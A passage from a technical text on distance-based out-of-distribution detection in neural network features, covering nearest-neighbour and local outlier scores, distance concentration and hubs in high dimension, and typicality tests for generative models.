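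### The nearest stored examples

A detector can also keep every training example and skip the search for centres. The score of Sun and colleagues works as follows.

1. Divide the penultimate feature vector of each training image by its length, and store the result.
2. Do the same for the new input, and compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these distances, r_k, as the OOD score.

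The score amounts to a density estimate. A ball of radius r_k around the input contains k of the N examples, and its volume is c·r_k^d for some constant c, so the density there is roughly k/(N·c·r_k^d). A large r_k therefore means a low density, whatever the shape of the clouds. The method still assumes that ordinary distance is meaningful. It does not rescale directions by their variance, so unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it can give different results after a linear change of the features.

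Without the division by length, the tenth-nearest horse in the example is about 3.8 units from the lorry but only 0.2 units from a point at the centre of either cloud, so the score now easily separates the two. With k = 600, the ranking reverses because each cloud has only 500 members. The 600th neighbour of a horse therefore lies in the other cloud, about 11.2 units away, while the lorry's is about 6.3 units away. A very small k has the opposite weakness, since with k = 1 a single stray lorry among the training pictures makes every similar lorry look familiar.

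Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With a random 1% of the ImageNet examples, the best k fell to 10. This fits the density formula, in which k and N appear only as the ratio k/N.

They compared the score with the Mahalanobis distance on the same networks, an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The figures are FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

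| Training data and method | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary classifier | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive with labels | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary classifier | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, contrastive with labels | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The averages hide large differences between OOD sets. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the neighbour score on three of the five sets. It accepted 9% of the house numbers in SVHN, against 28% for the neighbour score, but 84% of the scenes in Places, against 48%. On the ordinary ImageNet classifier, the neighbour score beat softmax confidence on average, but only because of its result on Textures. It did slightly worse on iNaturalist and Places. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of reference points, because the neighbour score depends heavily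 on dividing each feature vector by its length.

The main drawback of storing examples is the memory they need. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so storing them for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for the thousand class means. *CORE* (2026) also gives the 10-gigabyte figure. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) reduces the memory needed by storing each number in two bytes instead of four. Random sampling saves far more memory, and with 1% of the examples Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.3% on the ordinary ImageNet classifier, no worse than with all of them. Even with the full set, a fast search library kept the total time per image to 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence.

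Another way to save memory is to learn a small dictionary of representative vectors and describe each input as a combination of several of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (2024) reports that this method's AUROC is four points higher than that of nearest neighbours on features from a pre-trained text model.

### Correcting for local density

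A single threshold on r_k works poorly when some clouds are much denser than others. Suppose neighbouring sheep are 0.1 units apart, neighbouring horses are 1 unit apart, and a lorry is 0.5 units from the sheep. That is five times the normal distance between neighbouring sheep, but any threshold low enough to flag the lorry would also flag the horses.

The local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, introduced for finding odd records in databases, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. For a point p and a neighbour o, let

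reach(p, o) = max(r_k(o), distance from p to o)

where r_k(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. The maximum smooths out random variation among very close points. The local density of p is 1 divided by the average of reach(p, o) over its k nearest neighbours. The factor is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of p. Deep inside a cloud it is close to 1, however dense the cloud. In the example, the lorry's local density is about 1/0.5 = 2 and that of the nearby sheep is 1/0.1 = 10, so its factor is about 5.

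Breunig and colleagues found that the factor rises and falls irregularly as k grows, even for Gaussian data. They recommend using a k of at least 10 and taking the largest factor over a range of k values. In one of their examples, a group of 35 points near a cluster of 500 started to look unusual only at k = 45. A few dozen mislabelled training images could likewise look like a normal cluster when k is small.

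In *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021) applied the factor to network features with k = 20. They considered the choice of k unimportant for data sets as large as theirs. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, a version with a separate model for each class reached an AUROC of 93.2%, compared with 90.5% for the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues. The two methods scored nearly the same on most of the easier ID/OOD pairs. Both methods combined several layers using weights tuned on OOD examples, so neither result was obtained with a detector that had seen only familiar data.

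Sun and colleagues, however, found that the local outlier factor performed worse than the plain neighbour distance. On CIFAR-10 features from contrastive training with labels, its average FPR95 was 40.1%, against 11.1% for the plain distance. One possible reason is that the correction for density also lowers the outlier scores of OOD inputs that land where training examples are sparse.

### Combining and revising the choices

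*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score and computes the two scores from different features. The nearest-neighbour score uses feature vectors from the penultimate layer, each divided by its length. The Mahalanobis score uses only the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer. It uses one mean for all the data and adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The smallest and largest values restore some of the information about magnitude that dividing by length removes. The table gives average AUROCs.

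| Training data and OOD group | Mahalanobis part | Neighbours alone | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet, near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

The benefit depends on the kind of OOD input. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the combination raised the AUROC on SVHN from 84.2% to 97.7%, but lowered it on handwritten digits from 82.4% to 77.7%. Because the method adds the two scores, a weak Mahalanobis score can make the combination perform worse than a good neighbour score alone, as it did on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining scores does not adapt to the data.

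*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) keeps the class means and the tied covariance matrix but discards the directions in which the features vary least. It uses CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions, without retraining them for the new classes. A given task may use only part of such a model's feature space, and dividing by the tiny variances of the unused directions would magnify noise. *ReMaD* keeps the highest-variance directions that together account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the eigenvalues fall off slowly.

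Across three models and four training sets, ReMaD had a higher average AUROC than both Euclidean and plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The gains over plain Mahalanobis were largest on far OOD for ImageNet, where the AUROC of the model MetaCLIP2 rose from 82.8% to 90.6%. On near OOD for ImageNet, the three models gained only two to three points and reached 66% to 76%. ReMaD stores only 2 to 6 megabytes per training set. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did not test nearest neighbours, which they consider too resource-intensive for large data sets, so their results do not show whether class means are the better reference for these models.

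*Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) measures an input's distance from a plane fitted along the directions that account for most of the variation. ReMaD, by contrast, measures distance only within the directions it keeps. Neither method would detect the lorry between the two horse clouds, because it lies on the line through both clouds and at the class mean.

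The storage figures below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at four bytes per number.

| Reference points | Assumption | Storage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means, tied covariance | One compact cloud per label, all of the same shape | 25 MB | Accepts inputs in a gap within a class |
| Cluster centres, own covariances | A known number of compact clouds | 17 MB per cluster | Too few clusters hide gaps; too many make the covariances unreliable |
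| k-th nearest example | Ordinary distance means the same everywhere | 10 GB, or 100 MB with a 1% sample | Misses inputs close to a dense cloud; can reverse the ranking if k exceeds a cloud's size |
| Local outlier factor | Neighbouring examples have similar density | Slightly over 10 GB | Excuses inputs where training examples are sparse |

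## Why distances become alike as dimension grows

Detectors that use class means, cluster centres or stored examples all measure an input's distance from those points, so they work only if the distances for unfamiliar inputs differ clearly from those for familiar ones. In a space of many dimensions, the distances between random points vary little relative to their size. This tendency, called distance concentration, is easy to prove for independent features, but it does less harm than early accounts suggested.

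### Two random points

Let x and y be independent points whose d coordinates are independent standard Gaussian variables. In each coordinate, the difference x_i − y_i is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of these d differences, which makes it twice a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. That variable has mean d and variance 2d, and doubling it quadruples the variance, so the squared distance has mean 2d, variance 8d and standard deviation √(8d). The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

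√(8d)/(2d) = √(2/d)

| d | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 126 | 0.03 |

Dice behave the same way. The total of two dice averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2.4, or 35% of the mean. With 200 dice, the average total is a hundred times larger, at 700, but the standard deviation is only ten times larger, at 24. That is 3.5% of the mean, because high and low rolls mostly cancel. The principle extends beyond sums. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, cite the mathematician Michel Talagrand's summary: a quantity that depends smoothly on many independent variables, and not too much on any one of them, is practically constant.

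The distance is the square root of this sum. For large d, its mean is about √(2d) and its standard deviation stays close to 1. At d = 2,000, distances are about 63, give or take 1. Distances look alike in high dimension only because they grow while their spread stays about the same.

### The nearest and the farthest point

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that the effect carries over to nearest-neighbour search, under a much weaker condition than independent features. Take n data points drawn independently from one distribution, and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point, and D_min and D_max the smallest and largest of the n distances. If the variance of D/E[D] tends to zero as d grows, then for every ε > 0

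P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min) → 1

For any margin ε, however small, the farthest point will almost certainly lie within that margin of the nearest once d is large enough. The proof has three steps.

1. The ratio D/E[D] has mean 1 by construction. Since its variance tends to zero, Chebyshev's inequality puts it within any fixed δ of 1 with a probability that tends to 1.
2. The number of points n stays fixed, so the same holds for all n ratios at once.
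3. When all the ratios lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, D_max/D_min is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which is below 1 + ε for small enough δ.

The theorem also holds if a fixed power of the distance, such as its square, meets the condition. The Gaussian example meets it because the relative variance of the squared distance is 2/d.

A limit theorem doesn't show how fast distances become alike as dimension grows, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. This ratio fell by six orders of magnitude at 10 dimensions, and at 20 dimensions it was only 4. For 50,000 standard Gaussian points in 512 dimensions, a normal approximation puts the farthest point only about 25% farther away than the nearest. These numbers match the size of the CIFAR-10 training set and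 the feature dimension of Lee and colleagues' ResNet.

Distances can become alike even when the features are correlated or have very unequal variances. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the i-th feature has variance 1/i. Distances still become alike as features are added, because the later features together eventually outweigh the first few, but this happens much more slowly than with equal variances. With 2,000 such features, the squared distance has a relative spread of 0.22, the same as for about 40 independent features of equal variance. Whitening removes this advantage because it gives every direction the same variance.

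Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, added the converse. If the sample is large enough for the expected distance to lie between D_min and D_max, every ratio D/E[D] lies between D_min/D_max and D_max/D_min. When D_max/D_min tends to 1, both bounds tend to 1, and so does D/E[D]. They conclude that the variance of D/E[D], called the relative variance, tends to zero. (Strictly, this last step also requires that very rare, very large distances do not dominate the variance.) The relative variance can therefore be used as a practical test. If it levels off above zero as the number of features grows, the nearest and farthest points remain distinguishable.

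### Changing the norm

Euclidean distance belongs to a family of distances, the L_k norms. An L_k norm raises each absolute coordinate difference to the power k, adds up the results and takes the k-th root. With k = 2 this is Euclidean distance, and with k = 1 it is Manhattan distance, the plain sum of the absolute differences. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, compared these norms by their relative contrast, (D_max − D_min)/D_min. For two uniformly distributed points, with distances measured from the origin, the expected relative contrast at large d is approximately

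C · √(1/(2k + 1)) / √d

where C is the same constant for every k. Every norm therefore loses contrast at the same rate, and the choice of k changes only a constant factor. Moving from Euclidean to Manhattan distance raises that factor from 0.45 to 0.58, which increases the contrast as much as discarding 40% of the features would. The absolute gap D_max − D_min depends on k much more strongly, because it scales as d^(1/k − 1/2). It grows like √d for Manhattan distance, stays level for Euclidean distance and shrinks to zero for k = 3 and above.

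In simulations with ten points, Manhattan distance had higher relative contrast than Euclidean distance in 85% of trials at two dimensions and 97% at twenty. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore recommend small values of the distance exponent k, including fractions below 1.

A new norm improves a detector only if it ranks inputs better, which more contrast does not guarantee. For example, squaring every Euclidean distance roughly doubles the relative contrast in high dimension but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. *The concentration of fractional distances* (2007) also defends alternative distances as a remedy for concentration, though Durrant and Kabán cite it for the warning that careless use of such remedies can make results worse. Any L_k norm other than the Euclidean one depends on the choice of axes, so using it after whitening means a Mahalanobis-type score is no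 longer invariant to linear changes of the features.

### Hubs

High dimension also distorts which points become neighbours. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, since every point has k neighbours. But in high dimension a few points, called hubs, appear in a great many neighbour lists, while others appear in almost none. Using 10,000 random points, k = 5 and Euclidean distance, they measured this imbalance by the skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few counts are very large.

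| d | Uniform features | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 19.2 |

Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. The squared distance between a query q and a stored point x is

|q|² + |x|² − 2 q·x

The first term, |q|², is the same for every stored point, so it does not affect the ranking. The second term, |x|², differs between stored points but is the same for every query, so it favours points with a small |x|² in every search. For standard Gaussian data, |x|² has variance 2d and 2 q·x has variance of about 4d, so about a third of the variance between candidates does not depend on the query. This matters little in two or three dimensions, because most points have close neighbours.

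Sun and colleagues divide every feature vector by its length in their neighbour score, which makes |x|² equal for all points. Cosine similarity also ignores length, and Radovanović and colleagues found no such skew when they used it on Gaussian data, but hubs still appeared for uniform data between 0 and 1. Those uniform data are not centred on the origin, and neither are the features of a network whose last activation is a ReLU, so normalising the length of those features may not remove hubs.

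Across 50 real data sets, the rank correlation between the number of features and the skewness was 0.62. But real data were less skewed than random data of the same dimension. One data set of 6,000 points with 5,000 features had a skewness of only 1.97.

### Correlated features and clusters

The theorem does not apply when the relative variance stays above zero. The simplest case is a set of points that each have the same value in every coordinate. These points lie on a line, and adding coordinates only rescales the distances between them. Beyer and colleagues also simulated points on a plane within spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and found about as much contrast as in ordinary two-dimensional data.

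Durrant and Kabán studied a more realistic case, in which one hidden factor y affects many features at once:

x_i = a_i y + δ_i

Here a_i is a fixed weight and δ_i is independent noise with variance v. If every weight is 1, the relative variance of the squared distance from the origin tends to

Var(y²) / (E[y²] + v)²

With y uniform between 0 and 2 and v = 1, the limit is 1.42/(1.33 + 1)² = 0.26. Independent Gaussian features have about the same relative variance at d = 8, but here it stays at that level however many features there are. Features that don't depend on y make distances concentrate again. If y affects only a tenth of the features, the noise term in the formula becomes 10v and the limit falls to 0.011, as for 180 independent features. Distances stay spread out only if the shared variation grows as fast as the noise when features are added.

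Clusters are the other exception. Suppose horses and sheep form two round clouds in 512 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and a squared distance of 320 between their means. The squared distance between two horses averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64. Between a horse and a sheep it averages 1,344, with a standard deviation of 82. Taking square roots of the averages gives distances of 32 and 36.7, a difference of only 15%. Yet a random horse and sheep are farther apart than two random horses in about 99.9% of comparisons, because both kinds of distance vary little around their averages.

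Beyer and colleagues argue that when data form clusters, it is meaningful to retrieve the whole cluster around a query, but picking the single point nearest the query remains arbitrary. If the query lies outside every cluster, they argue, even the choice of the nearest cluster becomes meaningless. This is a serious objection to search but not to detection, because a detector doesn't have to decide which cluster is nearest. It can easily flag a lorry that is almost equally far from all ten species if the lorry is farther from them than familiar animals usually are from their own species.

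### Correct neighbours with vanishing contrast

Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, studied whether noise changes which of two points is the nearer one. Let y be truly closer to x than z is. Now add independent noise, symmetric and with the same distribution, to every coordinate of all three points. The signal is the true difference between the squared distances:

S = |x − z|² − |x − y|²

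Each coordinate adds noise to the observed difference, but the noise partly cancels across coordinates, so the total noise grows only as √d. If S grows more slowly than √d, the probability that y still appears closer tends to 1/2. If S grows faster than √d, and the true differences in single coordinates stay bounded, the probability tends to 1. Neither limit depends on the strength of the noise.

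In the worked example, x and y are both at the origin and the i-th coordinate of z is i^(−1/α). Each new coordinate separates z from the other two points less than the one before, and the decline is slower for larger α. The signal S is the sum of i^(−2/α), which grows as d^(1 − 2/α). That is d^(1/3) for α = 3, √d for α = 4 and d^(2/3) for α = 6, so S grows faster than √d only when α is greater than 4.

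For Gaussian noise with variance 1, their formula gives the noise in the observed difference a variance of 12d + 8S. With α = 6 and d = 10,000, S is 695 and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 354. The signal is therefore 1.96 standard deviations above zero, so y appears closer with probability 97.5%. The table gives this probability for three values of α. The last column shows how much farther away z typically appears than y when α = 6.

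| d | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 6 | Extra distance to z, α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 69% | 80% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 72% | 97.5% | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 72% | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

With α = 6, the neighbour becomes almost certain to be correct while the two distances become almost equal. Simulations by Vandaele and colleagues with up to 10,000 dimensions agreed with the theory. Relative contrast tended to zero for every finite α they tried, including values for which the neighbours were correct increasingly often, so low contrast is poor evidence that distances carry no information.

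Vandaele and colleagues found the same threshold of α = 4 when they tried to recover the order of 25 noisy points along a line. Five of six methods for reducing dimension, including principal component analysis, improved as d grew when α was above 4 and got worse when it was below 4. The exception was a neural autoencoder, which had trouble converging in high dimension. They concede that the condition is hard to check in practice, because people rarely know which features are irrelevant.

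### Measurements on synthetic and real vectors

Search systems for language models store passages of text as feature vectors, or embeddings, and retrieve those closest to a question. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) examined how concentration might affect such systems, using only synthetic data. The data were sets of 500 random vectors with 2 to 10,000 dimensions, drawn from seven standard distributions. As the dimension grew, relative contrast fell and hubs became more pronounced. The gap in cosine similarity between the best match and its competitors also narrowed, so small disturbances changed the top result more often. Once the features were standardized, all the distributions behaved nearly alike beyond about 100 dimensions.

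These results confirm the theory for independent features but provide little evidence about real embeddings. Independent random vectors have no meaningful neighbours, so a small disturbance changes which one is nearest, as expected. Lopez Fune used synthetic data to isolate the effect of geometry, and acknowledges that the structure of real embeddings may strengthen or weaken that effect.

Measurements on real vectors show much more variation. In *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, He, Kumar and Chang (2012) divided the mean distance from a query by the distance to its nearest neighbour. A ratio near 1 means that the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the average vector. They used four kinds of image vectors that predate today's neural features, including the hand-designed descriptions SIFT and GIST, with 95,000 vectors of each kind.

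| Image vectors | Features | Directions holding 85% of the variance | Mean distance / nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 |
| SIFT | 128 | 40 | 4.23 |
| GIST | 384 | 71 | 1.78 |
| Counts of local image features | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 |

The contrast follows the third column much more closely than the second. Colour histograms have more than ten times as many features as SIFT but slightly more contrast. This fits an explanation Ting and Zhu mention for why nearest-neighbour classifiers are reasonably accurate in high dimension, which is that real data often vary along relatively few directions.

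Durrant and Kabán found a similar difference between text and gene data. Distances were well spread out in four text collections with roughly 4,500 to 13,600 features, but not in a cancer data set with 9,857 gene measurements per sample. For every cancer sample, at least half of the others were within 1.3 times the distance to its nearest neighbour. Sample size may explain part of the difference. The cancer set had only 25 samples, and He and colleagues showed that contrast rises with the number of stored points, though only slowly in high dimension.

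## When high dimension hides an unusual input and when it exposes one

Distances in many dimensions can look nearly equal and still rank inputs correctly, and detection depends only on the ranking. Whether more dimensions improve the ranking depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones. To exclude estimation error, we assume a single class with Gaussian features and a detector that uses the true mean and covariance matrix. As shown earlier, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² of a familiar input then has mean d and variance 2d.

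### A shift of fixed length

Let horses be the familiar class. Suppose the whitened features of a lorry are x + s, where x varies like the features of a horse and s is a fixed vector of length δ. Then

D² = |x + s|² = |x|² + 2 x·s + δ²

The first term has mean d and variance 2d. The second has mean 0 and variance 4δ², and it is uncorrelated with the first because x and −x are equally likely. A lorry's squared distance therefore has mean d + δ² and variance 2d + 4δ².

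The score of a random lorry minus that of a random horse has mean δ² and variance (2d + 4δ²) + 2d = 4d + 4δ². For large d this difference is roughly Gaussian, and the AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / √(4d + 4δ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. With δ = 8 and d = 200, the fraction is 64/√1,056 = 1.97, which gives about 98%. The last two columns of the table show the shift needed for an AUROC of 95%, and how far a typical horse lies from the mean.

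| d | AUROC at δ = 8 | Shift needed for 95% | Typical distance, √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 99.9% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 98% | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| 2,000 | 76% | 12.4 | 44.7 |
| 20,000 | 59% | 21.7 | 141.4 |

A shift of 8 standard deviations would be unmistakable in one dimension, but at d = 2,000 a threshold that accepts 95% of horses also accepts almost three-quarters of the lorries, because random variation in the other directions masks the shift.

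Once d is much larger than δ², the formula reduces to Φ(δ²/(2√d)). To keep the AUROC constant, δ must then grow as the fourth root of d, so ten times as many dimensions require a shift about 1.8 times as long. The distances themselves grow faster, in proportion to √d. Since δ² must grow as √d, the result matches the threshold that Vandaele and colleagues found for noisy neighbours, where the difference in squared distance had to outgrow √d.

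The direction of s does not appear in the formula. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated a shift of length 8 in 2,000 uncorrelated dimensions along one axis, half of the axes or all of them, and found no significant difference between the three. With 50,000 points in each group, the formula predicts that the mean scores of OOD and ID points differ by 158 standard errors, and they measured 154. With 5,000 points it predicts 50, and they measured only 39, probably because their detector had to estimate the covariance matrix.

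No other score can do much better without more information about the shift. In *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations*, Li and Neykov (2026) review the problem of deciding from one Gaussian vector whether its mean is zero. A test that must work for every direction of shift cannot reliably detect shifts much shorter than d^(1/4), a result they credit to Ingster and Suslina. A test based on squared length reaches this limit, up to a constant factor.

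If the direction s is known, a detector can measure only the coordinate along s. Its AUROC is then Φ(δ/√2), which is above 99.99% for δ = 8, regardless of d. If s is known only to lie in the span of k directions, the detector can ignore the rest, and k replaces d in the formula. For δ = 8, narrowing 2,000 directions to the right 20 would raise the AUROC from 76% to above 99.9%. Li and colleagues gained an average of over 10 points this way on four ImageNet networks, but they needed the OOD images to choose the directions.

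### A small difference in every direction

Now suppose the lorries have the same mean as the horses but 10% more variance in every whitened direction. A single direction is nearly useless, with an AUROC of 51.5%. Over d directions, the lorries' squared distance has mean 1.1d and variance 1.21 × 2d. The mean score rises by 0.1d, while the standard deviation for horses is only √(2d), so

AUROC ≈ Φ(0.1d / √(4.42d)) = Φ(0.048√d)

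| d | Rise in mean score | Rise in ID standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 200 | 20 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3.2 | 98% |

Each added dimension helps here because the evidence grows in proportion to d, while the noise grows only in proportion to √d. Concentration hid the fixed shift, but here it makes the lorries easier to detect because it keeps the horses' scores in a narrow band.

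A change in correlations can have this effect even if no feature's variance changes. Maciejewski and colleagues gave 1,000 of their 2,000 ID features a pairwise correlation of 0.5 and left the OOD features uncorrelated. The ID data then have a variance of only 0.5 in 999 directions. The OOD data have a variance of 1 in those directions, or 2 after whitening, which raises their mean score by about 1,000 (16 ID standard deviations). The shift of length 8 adds only 64 when the features are uncorrelated. In the simulation, with 20,000 training points, the gap between OOD and ID scores grew from 95 to 1,278 standard errors.

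Most real differences probably fall between the two cases. Suppose 200 directions have the extra 10% of variance and another 1,800 have no difference. The 200 informative directions alone give an AUROC of 75%. With all 2,000, the mean still rises by 20, but the standard deviation for horses grows from 20 to 63, and the AUROC drops to 59%. It was 98% when all 2,000 directions were informative. How well the score works therefore depends on the total rise in the mean relative to √(2d), the standard deviation for horses, and not on d alone. Every added direction increases the standard deviation, but only informative ones add to the rise in the mean.

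This also gives a rough rule for when an extra direction helps. Let S be the total rise in the mean score over d directions, which equals S/√(2d) standard deviations. A new direction that adds a to the rise changes this to (S + a)/√(2(d + 1)). For large d, the new direction improves detection if a is more than S/(2d), which is half the average contribution of the existing directions.

### Inputs that lie too close to the mean

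If the lorries have 10% less variance than the horses in every direction, their mean score falls by 0.1d. At d = 2,000 the AUROC is then 1%, far worse than chance, because almost every lorry scores as more familiar than almost every horse. This may be why the brain recordings looked more familiar after a high-pass filter removed their slow waves. In image networks, unusually short feature vectors can cause the same failure.

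These errors are possible because familiar inputs in high dimension lie in a thin shell far from the mean. Their D² is close to d, so D is close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At d = 2,000, about 95% of horses lie between 43.3 and 46.1 from the mean. A point at the mean gets a score of 0, the most familiar score possible, although almost no horses lie near it.

The Gaussian density is highest at the centre, but there is very little volume there. A ball of radius √2,000 extends to the middle of the shell, and a ball of half that radius has 2^2,000, or about 10^602, times less volume. The density anywhere in the smaller ball is at most exp(1,000), or about 10^434, times the density at the surface of the larger one. The probability of landing in the smaller ball is therefore at most about 10^−168.

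*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes this as the explanation for a failure of generative models that learn a probability density over images and can produce new images by sampling from it. Glow, one such model, gives house numbers from SVHN a higher density than its own training images when trained on CIFAR-10, yet images sampled from it never look like house numbers. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of just 6.4% on this pair when low density is used as the OOD score. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave its highest density to an entirely black image, which it never generated.

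### Two-sided tests and their cost

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether inputs are typical, which means that their density is close to what the model usually gives its own data. Let H be the entropy of the distribution p, the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from it. A batch of M inputs is typical if

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H| ≤ ε

For one input and a whitened Gaussian, this condition is ½|D² − d| ≤ ε. The two-sided test flags inputs that are too close to the mean as well as inputs that are too far from it.

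1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training set.
2. Draw many random batches of size M from held-out familiar data, and compute the left-hand side of the condition for each.
3. Set ε so that 99% of these batches pass.
4. Flag a new batch if it exceeds ε.

The table gives the share of OOD batches flagged in four of their experiments. PixelCNN is another generative model, FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and NotMNIST contains pictures of letters.

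| Model and training data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging M scores leaves the gap between the means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √M. For the lorries shifted by 8 at d = 2,000, averaging ten scores would raise the AUROC of the ordinary one-sided score from 76% to 99%. But a detector usually has to score one image at a time, and ten images in a row may not come from the same source.

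The densities of the NotMNIST letters matched those of the clothing almost exactly, so no density threshold could separate them, however large the batch. Glow trained on photographs of faces had the same problem with both CIFAR sets.

A two-sided test is also worse at detecting inputs that are too far away. With |D² − d| as the score for single inputs, the AUROC for the shifted lorries drops from 76% to about 64%, because horses unusually close to the mean now get high scores too. For the lorries with 10% less variance, the AUROC rises from 1% to 98%. The two-sided test is worth using only if inputs too close to the mean are a real possibility.

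They seem to be rare for many kinds of data. Kim and colleagues compared 14 detectors on 47 collections of tabular data, most with fewer than 100 features. The plain one-sided density score of a normalizing flow, the same general kind of model as Glow, had the highest average AUROC, at 85.8%. It also did well on features that networks had extracted from images, reaching 95.3% on those from CIFAR-10, the best of seven neural detectors.

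Researchers also disagree about whether the thin shell explains the failures on images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) suggested that the models' densities may simply be inaccurate. Lily Zhang and colleagues later argued for this explanation, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recounts. Glow converts each image into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so Nalisnick and colleagues measured how far that vector lay from the sphere of radius √d. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged only 35% of SVHN batches at M = 25, while the density test flagged all of them. They suggest that the converted vectors are not Gaussian. Whitened network features need not be Gaussian either. Their average squared distance from the mean is still d, but the shell can be thick if some feature vectors lie much farther from the mean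 than others.

Li and colleagues object that the choice of statistic is arbitrary. The length of a Gaussian vector concentrates around √d, but the average of its coordinates concentrates too, around 0. At d = 2,000, a vector with every coordinate equal to 1 has exactly the typical length, but the average of its coordinates is 45 standard deviations too high. The centre has a typical average, but its length is 0, far below √d.

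Recent detectors use the same idea with a different statistic. *SCOPED* (2025) applies a typicality test to single inputs, with a threshold set on familiar data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SCOPED's statistic, which combines the slope of the log-density with its curvature. For a standard Gaussian, the statistic is close to 1 on the shell. Its usual value may differ for other distributions, but it varies little enough among familiar inputs that a departure in either direction indicates OOD data.

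### Measuring effective dimension

The number of features d overstates how many directions matter when most of the variance lies in a few of them. The participation ratio measures the effective dimension from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

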